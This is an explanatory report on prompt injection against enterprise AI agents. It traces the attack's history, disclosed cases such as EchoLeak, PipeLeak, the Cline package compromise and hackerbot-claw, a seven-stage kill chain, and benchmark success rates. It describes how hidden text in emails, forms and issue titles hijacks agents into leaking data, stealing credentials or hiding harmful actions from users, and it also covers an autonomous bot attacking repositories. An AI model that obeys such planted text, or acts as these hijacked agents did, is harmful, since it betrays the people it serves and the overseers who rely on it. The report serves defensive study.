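# Prompt injection against enterprise AI agents, and whether logging and human approval reduce it

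## What is prompt injection, and why are business agents open to it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and that text makes the model act against the intent of the application's developer or user. When the software can only chat, the usual result is a wrong or embarrassing answer. Companies now connect models to mailboxes, customer records and payment systems, so an attacker can use the same weakness to move money or leak files.

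The two remedies suggested most often are recording everything the system does and requiring a person to approve important actions. Whether either one helps depends largely on how the attack works.

### An agent reading its mail

An agent is a language model that uses tools, data and memory to take actions over several steps toward a goal. The term has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a chatbot by its loop, in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person.

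An accounts department might use an agent to keep its supplier records current. A supplier writes that its payment terms have moved from 30 days to 45, and an employee asks the agent to deal with the morning's supplier mail. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, descriptions of the available tools, and perhaps some notes saved from earlier tasks into a single block of text called the context window. This text is all the model has to work from when it produces its next output.

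That output is a tool call to fetch the unread mail. The harness runs it and adds the supplier's email to the context window. The model then outputs a call to look up the supplier's record, and the harness adds the result. A third call changes 30 to 45, and a fourth sends the supplier a short confirmation. Nothing has gone wrong, but an outsider wrote part of the text that determined the agent's actions. The agent has to act on such text to be useful.

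Agents also have memory and permissions. Memory carries information between steps or between tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides it into the active conversation, a store that lasts for one session, a long-term store, and learned patterns of tool use. Permissions determine what the agent's tools can reach. The agent's account, unlike the supplier's, can write to the payment record. In Anthropic's own products, a user can let each kind of action run freely, require approval for it, or block it.

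Each of these connections feeds text back to the model. In their 2026 joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom explain that data from tools and memory enters the context window, giving attackers more ways to reach the model. Chu adds that tool output typically enters with no explicit mark of how far to trust it.

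### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Now suppose the supplier's email also contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background. It is a request for any software that processes the message to send last year's invoices to an outside address. The employee doesn't see this paragraph, but the model receives it in the same way as the sentence about payment terms and may output the tool calls that carry out the request.

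In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants hostile text in content that the agent reads while working, such as an email, web page, ticket or document, so the attacker needs no account on the system. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text into the application, as when a customer tries to get a shop's support bot to ignore its instructions.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes both from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for napalm. Willison, a software developer who has written about these attacks since 2022, draws this distinction because developers who take prompt injection to mean jailbreaking tend to conclude that it is an embarrassment for the model vendor and not their own concern.

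Definitions of prompt injection differ. The Frontier Model Forum's definition of direct injection includes overriding a system's guardrails, which many people would call a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for text from a third party, which excludes the direct form. The indirect form, in which a stranger attacks an employee through the employee's own tool, matters most for business agents.

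Such text is already common on the web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed about 15,300 embedded instructions on some 11,700 pages. Around 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Roughly 4,000 of the instructions were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to identify bots, while some 1,500 were meant to manipulate somebody's reputation. The search used a list of 3,963 known phrases, so it will have missed more carefully worded instructions.

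An attack can last for weeks if the agent has memory. If the agent saves an injected instruction as a note, the note can affect an unrelated task long after the email is gone. Chu points out that this makes the attack harder to investigate, because the saving looks like an ordinary write to memory, the later use looks like an ordinary read, and no single session contains evidence of both.

### Where the idea came from

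Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 under the name "command injection". It became widely known that September, when Riley Goodside published a series of examples using GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. He asked GPT-3 to translate English text into French, but the text contained an order to print a taunt instead, and GPT-3 printed the taunt.

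Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, wrote up the examples the next day and popularised the name "prompt injection", which a Twitter user had also come up with in May. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

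Goodside's examples were direct prompt injections. In 2023, *Not what you've signed up for*, by Kai Greshake and colleagues, described indirect prompt injection and reported successful attacks on several models, including GPT-4. In these attacks, the attacker could be someone other than the user, and the user could be the victim.

### Why the model has no boundary to enforce

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a web form asks for a surname and the program pastes the visitor's answer straight into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. To prevent this, programmers use parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the query in advance and take the surname separately, so the database never treats the surname as a command.

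David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two misleads people because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way. A database treats instructions and data differently, but a language model handles only tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each one from all those before it. The developer's rules, the employee's request and the supplier's email reach the model as one sequence. Developers can wrap the email in tags, train the model to favour real instructions over text in the data that resembles them, or run a detector over the input. David C argues that these measures try to add a boundary between instructions and data to a technology that has none. They can make an attack less likely to work,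 but they don't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the email.

Developers intend agents to follow an order of authority. According to Chu, this is typically developer first, then operator (the company deploying the agent), user, and environment, which includes web pages, emails and tool results. Most implementations fail to enforce this order, and output from the environment feeds back into the agent's planning as if it were authoritative. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and considers it the root cause of indirect injection.

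Even with better labelling, the accounts agent could not disregard every request in an email, because the supplier's message is a request and acting on it is the job. Separating requests that belong to the employee's task from those that don't takes judgement, and attackers now exploit this difficulty. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering more than blunt commands, and reproduces one written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. For a filter, catching such a message is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

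### Is a complete fix possible?

David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He therefore advises that an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining security risk may have picked a bad use for a language model. OpenAI took much the same position that month. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its browser agent, compares the problem to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that even its combined layers of protection "are not a guarantee".

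Discussion of prompt injection became more optimistic over the summer of 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covered Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude Opus 5 was nearly immune to such attacks within the company's own software, with none succeeding in its browser tests. In August, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic remarked that the company should have titled a post about its coding agent "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026) replied that he would love to believe it, but he asked for more independent confirmation and described a kind of attack he did not think the product would stop.

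Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, argues that prevention is "impossible in the general case" but that blocking in specific cases is getting much better. The first claim is stronger than his argument supports. As a reader objected under the post, the problem may lie in current designs that run everything through one undifferentiated stream, and other designs seem possible. As far as published statements show, nobody sells a business agent built on such an alternative today.

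The laboratories have good reason to remain cautious despite their good test results. A test covers only the attacks that the testers tried on the product they tested, whereas a parameterised query holds against every input, including those no attacker has thought of yet. The best models of 2026 no longer follow every instruction that reaches them, and older descriptions that say they do are out of date. But resistance still varies widely between models, and a company deploying an agent has to plan for some attack getting through.

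### Three conditions that make a hijacked agent dangerous

The effect of an injection depends on what the agent can access. An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. The attacker's text can then get the agent to fetch the data and send it outside the organisation to a place the attacker can read. Security people call this last step exfiltration.

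This particular theft fails if any one of the properties is removed. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email assistant. Its owner could let it process mail only from trusted senders, limit which part of the inbox it can open, or allow it to send mail only to approved recipients. Each restriction makes the assistant somewhat less useful, and the first could severely limit the accounts agent, because new suppliers would not yet be on its list of trusted senders.

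As described, that agent has all three properties because it reads mail from outside, opens supplier records and sends replies. Removing its ability to send email might not stop data from leaving, because any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image. Companies can also give an agent all three properties without meaning to. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to tools and data, encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Willison complains that vendors can no longer protect users who combine tools themselves.

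The trifecta describes data theft, but a payments agent can do harm without any data leaving. Suppose the hidden paragraph in the supplier's email contained a request to replace the bank account on record. The attack would need only that untrusted content and an agent with the power to change the record. OpenAI's 2026 account of agent design uses two broader terms from software security. An attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). For business agents, the trifecta's third condition is therefore better read as the ability to act or to send data out.

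### The confused deputy

The accounts agent is in the position of a "confused deputy", an older computer security term for a trusted program that someone with less authority misuses to do what they could not do themselves. The supplier cannot change the payment record, but it can send messages to the agent, which can change it.

The joint guidance from six agencies (two of them American) illustrates this with an invented procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and, through it, uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts. The agent acts under its own trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

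Developers can fix a confused deputy in conventional software by making the program check whom it is acting for. David C regards language models as "inherently confusable", because the confusion comes from how they process text. He recommends designing the system so that the damage would be tolerable even if an attacker had direct access to every tool the agent can call.

### Recording and interrupting

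Observability means recording what an agent read, decided and did, so that people can search its behaviour, set alerts on it and reconstruct it. The usual unit is the trace, a linked record of all the model and tool calls in one task.

An approval checkpoint, also called human-in-the-loop review, is a point where an agent must wait for a person to allow or refuse an action. The six agencies want one wherever an error would have serious consequences. They want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions require approval.

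Observability provides a record of what an agent does, while a checkpoint pauses an action until a person has reviewed it. In the accounts department, a full trace would show that the agent had read the hidden paragraph and sent the invoices, though perhaps not until some time after they had gone. A checkpoint on outgoing mail would hold the message for review, and the safety of the invoices would then depend on how carefully the reviewer read it.

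## How have attacks on deployed business agents unfolded?

Security researchers carried out most of the disclosed attacks on business agents. They attack a product, tell its maker and then publish their findings. A few attacks came from people acting without permission, and one of these installed unwanted software on developers' computers. Both kinds show that an attack can work on a product companies use, but the unauthorized ones can also show who noticed, how long that took and what harm the attack did.

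### An email to the office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot drafts emails, summarises documents and answers questions from a company's own files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal data through it by emailing an employee. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The email read like ordinary business correspondence and sat in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot something about work. Copilot searches for relevant material before it answers, so the email entered the context window along with internal documents. Copilot was using the employee's access, so it could read every message and file that the employee could open. Its answer contained private data, which the employee's software sent out in a web request that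 it made automatically while displaying the answer.

The employee did not approve or click on anything, and saw at most what looked like a broken image. Microsoft had already given the product an injection classifier, a filter for external links and a list of permitted web domains, but the researchers' attack got past all three. Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The details came out on 11 June.

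Reddy and Gujral call this the first known prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". The only known exfiltration occurred in researchers' own tests, and Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. These scores rate how bad an attack would be, not whether one has happened.

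The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. If a user had connected Deep Research to Gmail, hidden text in an email could make the agent collect data from the inbox and send it out. OpenAI fixed this in August 2025, again with no known victims. Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, so a company that logged only its users' browsers and its own devices might have had no record of the outgoing request.

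### A web form that feeds the sales agent

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work on customer records. Many companies have a public web form where prospective customers leave contact details, and the software stores each entry as a sales lead. An agent may read that entry later, much as the accounts agent reads a supplier's email.

Noma Labs showed in 2025 that text typed into a form could take over a Salesforce agent and make it send out customer records. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists this attack as ForcedLeak. Salesforce let the agent send data only to web domains on a trusted list, but one of those domains had expired and anyone could buy it for $5.

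Capsule Security later found another way to attack a Salesforce agent through a public lead form, which it called PipeLeak. Claw Times reported that the attacker needed no login. The agent used its own access to fetch customer records and then emailed them to an outside address, and Capsule found no cap on how many records it would send. When the flaw became public, Salesforce had issued neither a CVE number nor an advisory. Salesforce then told reporters that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that a person must now confirm an agent's email actions by default.

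That new default implies that Agentforce agents could previously send such emails without human review unless the customer had required it. Of all the vendors' fixes, only this one consisted of adding an approval step.

### Coding agents that read strangers' comments

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem (an "issue") or propose a change to the code (a "pull request"). A project can set up a workflow, an automated job that starts when an issue or pull request arrives. Increasingly, the job includes a coding agent that reviews the change or sorts the issue.

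The security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, found that AI coding agents could leak a project's credentials. Guan named the attack method "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes successful attacks on three products: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes for security flaws; Google's Gemini CLI Action, which does routine coding tasks; and GitHub's Copilot agent, which works on issues that people assign to it.

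The hostile text was in titles, issues and comments. The agents ran with the project's permissions, in the same environment as its passwords and keys. The stolen credentials leaked through GitHub itself, in one case as an entry in a security report. Permission to post where it works can therefore give an agent the third part of Willison's trifecta, a way to communicate with the outside world.

Two of the three agents started work as soon as the text arrived. Copilot started only after a person assigned the issue to it, which was a weak check because the instruction was in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display.

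All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its flaw critical and paid $100, Google paid $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 while classing the problem as a known limitation of the architecture. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had responded by adding protective wording to its agent's standing instructions and that Anthropic had blocked a single tool. He argues that both agents still have more tools than their jobs require. He also thinks the attack on Anthropic's agent still works in principle, but he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

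### The attack that reached Cline's users

An attack of this kind on a live project, the open-source coding assistant Cline, followed a similar path. In December 2025, Cline's makers set up an agent running Anthropic's Claude to sort GitHub issues. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run commands on its host machine without anyone's approval.

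The researcher Adnan Khan spotted the danger and reported it privately to Cline on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act on the report. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) lists three more attempts by Khan to reach Cline, two by email and one by direct message. Meanwhile, someone else had found the public copy of the project where Khan was testing the idea. On 28 January, that person opened an issue on the real project and put the hostile text in the issue's title.

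The sorting agent had limited permissions, but it shared storage with the job that built Cline's nightly releases, and that job had the keys for publishing new versions. Bargury concludes that the attacker got from the sorting agent to the release job and took the keys.

Khan went public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and started replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong key for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. Staff checked a management page that showed no active keys, but the page did not list the exposed key. On 17 February somebody used the exposed key, which still worked, to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Bargury attributes the break-in and the publication to the same unknown person.

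For about eight hours, anyone who installed the tool also received OpenClaw, a separate agent with full access to the computer. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of machines affected was probably lower than the headline's 4,000, since automated systems also download packages.

It is unclear whether this was a crime or a stunt. OpenClaw is legitimate software, the rest of the package was unchanged, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. Bargury thinks the evidence fits a bug hunter demonstrating a flaw better than a malicious campaign, partly because the same account had been probing a test repository another company had set up for that purpose. Cline calls the impact on users low. Bargury's objection to the low severity rating is reasonable, because whoever held that key could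 have shipped malware to the same people.

Cline afterwards compared its releases over the whole period with their source code and build records, and found no other unauthorised version. The records had not revealed the attack in the 20 days between the hostile issue and the altered package. The one useful warning was a researcher's email, which nobody answered. Cline has since scrapped the sorting agent, limited any future one to read-only access, and stopped using long-lived publishing keys for npm.

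### hackerbot-claw

A few days after the altered package appeared, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began searching public projects for badly configured workflows. Its profile described it as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, a post for the security company StepSecurity, names seven targets between 21 February and 2 March, including Microsoft and Datadog projects. The post is inconsistent about how many of them the bot ran code on, giving at least four in one place and at least six in another.

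Prompt injection did none of the damage in this campaign, though discussions of prompt injection often mention it. The worst-hit target was Trivy, a widely used security scanner from Aqua Security. The bot stole a credential that was then used to make the project private, delete years of releases and push a suspicious file to a marketplace for editor extensions. It got in through a workflow that ran a stranger's code with the project's own permissions, so there was no model to deceive. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation, also places the fault in the workflow.

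The bot tried prompt injection twice on each of two projects and failed every time. On ambient-code, it replaced a file that the reviewing agent, Claude Code, loads as trusted guidance about the project. Claude identified both attempts as prompt injection and recommended against accepting the changes. The workflow also restricted Claude to a few commands for viewing changes and posting comments, so Sharma expects the attack would have failed even if Claude had followed the injected instructions.

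The other two attempts targeted an agent that assigns incoming issues to teams at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Datadog engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that the model carried on with its normal job both times, and that a successful injection would not have reached any sensitive secrets.

Datadog's timeline for a separate project is weaker evidence for monitoring. The bot exploited an ordinary coding flaw in a workflow. A language model that Datadog uses to examine every proposed change raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious change arrived. The bot's first command had run 16 seconds before the alert, but it failed. Eighteen minutes after the first attempt, the bot tried again and succeeded in adding a harmless change on a branch of its own. The flaw was fixed about eleven hours after the first attempt.

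Detection could hardly have been faster, but it still came after the action. Datadog's existing rules kept the damage small by preventing the workflow from altering the main code, approving its own changes or reaching critical secrets. Hamsen and colleagues credit both the monitoring and these limits, but judging by their timestamps, it was the limits that contained the damage.

### Criminals, and a supplier

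In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four teams of researchers had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites where criminals had hidden text meant to get visiting agents to make cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

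Haiou, a jailbreak bundle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, came to light in November. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) reports that it permanently changes the agent's trusted instructions so that the agent inserts advertisements for another company's service. Check Point Research, which discovered Haiou, calls this "prompt adware".

These reports show that people are building such attacks for profit, but planting hostile text on a web page does not mean an agent will make a payment. Brodt and colleagues date the first real financial loss to November 2024, when someone talked an agent called Freysa into handing over $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. Freysa was a public game whose players paid to try this, so it is a poor guide to what happens to a company.

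In December 2026, the hostile text came from a supplier, Alibaba Cloud. A developer was using an agent to run routine queries through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some replies were errors containing a request addressed to the agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the request was for details such as the user's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's operating instructions. The agent was running on the developer's computer and would have used the developer's access to collect them.

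The developer sent nothing and posted the finding on a Chinese forum. Alibaba Cloud confirmed the text was its own. It described the request as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of queries, and promised to stop returning such messages as prompts. That doesn't fully explain the request, because the developer later got the same reply to a single query. The company has not said whether it received any data, and it is unknown whether any other agent complied.

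Letting agents read only from trusted sources, a common piece of advice, would not have helped here, since the developer's checks indicated that the reply came from Alibaba Cloud's own service. As The Hacker News points out, a valid certificate verifies where a message came from but not whether its instructions are safe to follow.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues, who include Bruce Schneier, argue that "prompt injection" is too narrow a name for attacks like these because it covers only the first move. They call the hostile input "promptware", by analogy with malware. They then borrow the kill chain from conventional security, which divides an intrusion into stages so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. Theirs has seven:

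1. Initial access: the hostile text enters the model's context window. This is the prompt injection itself.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something that its training or its developer's instructions rule out. The authors equate this with jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked model takes stock of the files, tools and other agents within reach. In a conventional intrusion this happens before the break-in.
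4. Persistence: the text outlasts a single session, either in a document or mailbox that the agent will search again, or in the agent's long-term memory.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions, so the attacker can change its task from a distance. This requires persistence.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications. In a 2024 research demonstration called Morris II, email assistants copied the hostile text into the messages they sent.
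7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they came for, such as stolen data, a payment or control of a computer.

An attack can skip stages or run several together. EchoLeak had four: access, escalation, persistence and theft.

The figure people repeat from this paper, that 15 of 21 incidents went through four or more stages, covers only 2025 and January 2026. The full set contains 36 incidents and studies going back to February 2023, of which 22 reached four stages. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four, and no case went beyond five.

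The trend is real within the set, but nearly all the entries are researchers' demonstrations, so the rise partly reflects more ambitious researchers and products with more connections. Four stages is also easier to reach than it sounds. In EchoLeak, an email staying in a mailbox where Copilot could find it counted as "persistence". Only two of the 36 cases had command and control through the model itself, one against ChatGPT and one against Microsoft Copilot.

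Brodt and colleagues also noticed that attackers who get an agent to run code tend to switch to conventional methods from then on. The Cline attack happened too late to be in their set, but it fits this pattern. The attacker needed the agent only for the first step, then used shared storage and a stolen key. A complete trace of the agent's task would therefore have recorded only the beginning of the attack.

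### Why coding agents come up so often

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, tracks 53 agent projects, 28 of which are coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. These are counts of projects, not attacks. Among the 21 most recent cases in the kill-chain paper, coding assistants are the largest group with seven, and office products account for six.

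One reason is that coding agents are so common. According to an analysis by the investment firm a16z, coding leads every other business use of AI by nearly a factor of ten. Hamsen and colleagues counted more than 10,000 public workflows that use Anthropic's GitHub agent.

Coding agents also suit attackers because they can run code and have access to credentials, as Brodt and colleagues point out. An agent on a public project also has to read bug reports from strangers. Its code then goes to other people, which is how the Cline attacker reached thousands of installations through one agent. Human review does not always catch malicious code. In 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that a hostile issue could get GitHub Copilot to add a backdoor that passed review.

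Attacks on coding agents can also arrive through a project's own files, not just public comments. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon's coding agent in which hostile content in those files took effect once the user opened the project and sent the agent a message.

Some of the dominance is probably due to visibility. Open-source projects work in public, and Bargury could recover the deleted Cline issue from a public archive. OWASP's counts of security advisories, with 57 for the workflow platform n8n and 22 for Claude Code, are skewed towards projects that publish them. PipeLeak had no advisory when it became public. A prompt injection attack on a payments agent inside a bank would leave much less for outsiders to find.

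### The cases side by side

The hackerbot-claw column covers only its attempts at prompt injection, except where it states otherwise.

| | EchoLeak | Agentforce (ForcedLeak, PipeLeak) | Comment and Control | Cline | hackerbot-claw | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's job | Office assistant | Work on customer records | Review and write code | Sort GitHub issues | Review code, assign issues | Run cloud queries |
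| Where the text entered | Email | Public web form | Titles, issues and comments | Issue title | Project guidance file, issues | Error messages from the provider |
| Authority used | The employee's | The agent's own | The project's workflow | The project's workflow | The project's workflow | The developer's |
| What left or changed | Internal data, in tests | Customer records, in tests | Credentials, in tests | Publishing key stolen, altered package released | Nothing | Nothing known |
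| Human approval | None | None by default for PipeLeak's emails, it appears | None, though a person had to assign Copilot's issue | None | None | Not reported |
| Who discovered it | Aim Security | Noma Labs, Capsule Security | Guan and colleagues | Khan found the flaw | The targeted models flagged it | The developer |
| What changed afterwards | Fix on Microsoft's servers | PipeLeak scenario fixed, people confirm emails by default | Partial fixes | Agent removed, npm publishing keys replaced | Datadog tightened a different, vulnerable workflow | Provider promised to stop |
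| Kind of case | Demonstration | Demonstration | Demonstration | Unauthorised attack, motive unclear | Unauthorised attack | Supplier's countermeasure |
| Known victims | None | None | None | Cline and people who installed the package | None by injection; Aqua Security and others by ordinary flaws | None |

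## How often do attacks succeed against current agents?

The disclosed cases show that an attack can work but give little idea how often, because researchers write up the attempt that succeeded and seldom count the ones that failed. Success rates have to come from tests, and the results vary widely. During 2026, testers measured rates from zero to 91% against one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the testers chose to measure.

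### How testers arrive at a percentage

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. To measure it for the accounts agent, a tester would build a copy of the department with an invented mailbox and suppliers, then put a hostile email among the ordinary ones. The tester would give the agent a routine job, such as updating payment terms, and a program would then check whether last year's invoices reached the outside address. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the tester would repeat the job several times and divide the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts.

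Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security flaws, ran a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful thing and also hid it from the user. The rate would probably have been higher if harm alone had been enough.

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. All three figures are for the same model on the same test, so a vendor could choose which one to publicize.

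Success rates also depend on the kind of work the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, in which no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them.

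Finally, tests differ in whether their attacks are fixed or adaptive. A fixed test replays a stored list of attacks, which makes it easy to run and repeat. In an adaptive test, the attacker watches how the target responds and rewrites the attack until something works. Real attackers can adapt in this way, so a good score on a fixed test is only weak evidence that an agent would resist them.

### Benchmarks that wore out

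AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, was for a while the standard way to test agents for prompt injection, and weak models still do badly on it. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran modified versions of its banking tasks on nine small open models, with 576 test cases for each. The attacks took over the agent in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A small model that a company runs on its own machines may not resist attacks as well as the large commercial ones.

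Large models also did badly when enough people attacked them. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a month-long contest against 50 agents built on models from ten laboratories. The contestants made more than two million chat attempts and broke every agent.

Published defences fared no better once attackers adapted to them. *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences that had looked sound against fixed ones. Anthropic now cites that paper when it warns against relying on fixed lists of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had "saturated" the commonly used tests, scoring so well that the tests no longer revealed much, and that the company had trained its own automated attacker to find new weaknesses.

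### None out of 720

The best-known result of 2026 comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned to compare coding agents in July. Anthropic published the figures in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automated check of each action.

Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. The attackers aimed to cause irreversible harms such as data theft, financial fraud and phishing for passwords. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With auto mode off and no approval requests, the average success rate across Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, succeeded 5.83% of the time with an automated reviewer called Auto-review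 and 19.03% of the time with full access.

The Codex percentages correspond to 42 successful attacks with the reviewer and 137 without it, so Auto-review stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. For Claude, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if the average covers the same three models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test is good evidence that these Claude models resist this set of attacks, but it provides hardly any evidence of how well auto mode works.

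Anthropic paid for the comparison, and Trajectory Labs also does other security testing for it. Anthropic discloses several other limits. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than on any of the models in the results. This could have hurt the newer Claude models, because attacks tuned on a related model might transfer to them more easily, or helped them, because Anthropic had had time to fix whatever made Opus 4.7 vulnerable. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, which lacked the protections in the two companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

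### What a score of zero rules out

Zero successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, or about 0.4% for 720 attempts. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

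The bound assumes that all 720 attempts were independent. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each, and an attack that fails once against a model is likely to fail again. If the repeats add no information, n is 72 and the bound rises tenfold to 3/72, or about 4%.

A browser test in Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 suggests that repeated attempts at the same scenario are far from independent. The test made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. With safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded. If those successes had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about 26 scenarios, but they all occurred in ten, where the attack worked 29% of the time. The bound for the Trajectory Labs result is therefore probably well above 0.4%.

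Scenarios that look different may use the same trick. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) covers research suggesting that a large collection of recorded attacks may contain the same attack many times, and that training on more of them left agents easier to hijack. If some of the 72 scenarios share a trick, the effective number is even smaller.

Both bounds also assume that the next attack comes from the same pool as the ones in the test, but an attacker who studies the product isn't limited to that pool. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger made a targeted attack on Claude Code in auto mode within weeks and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries.

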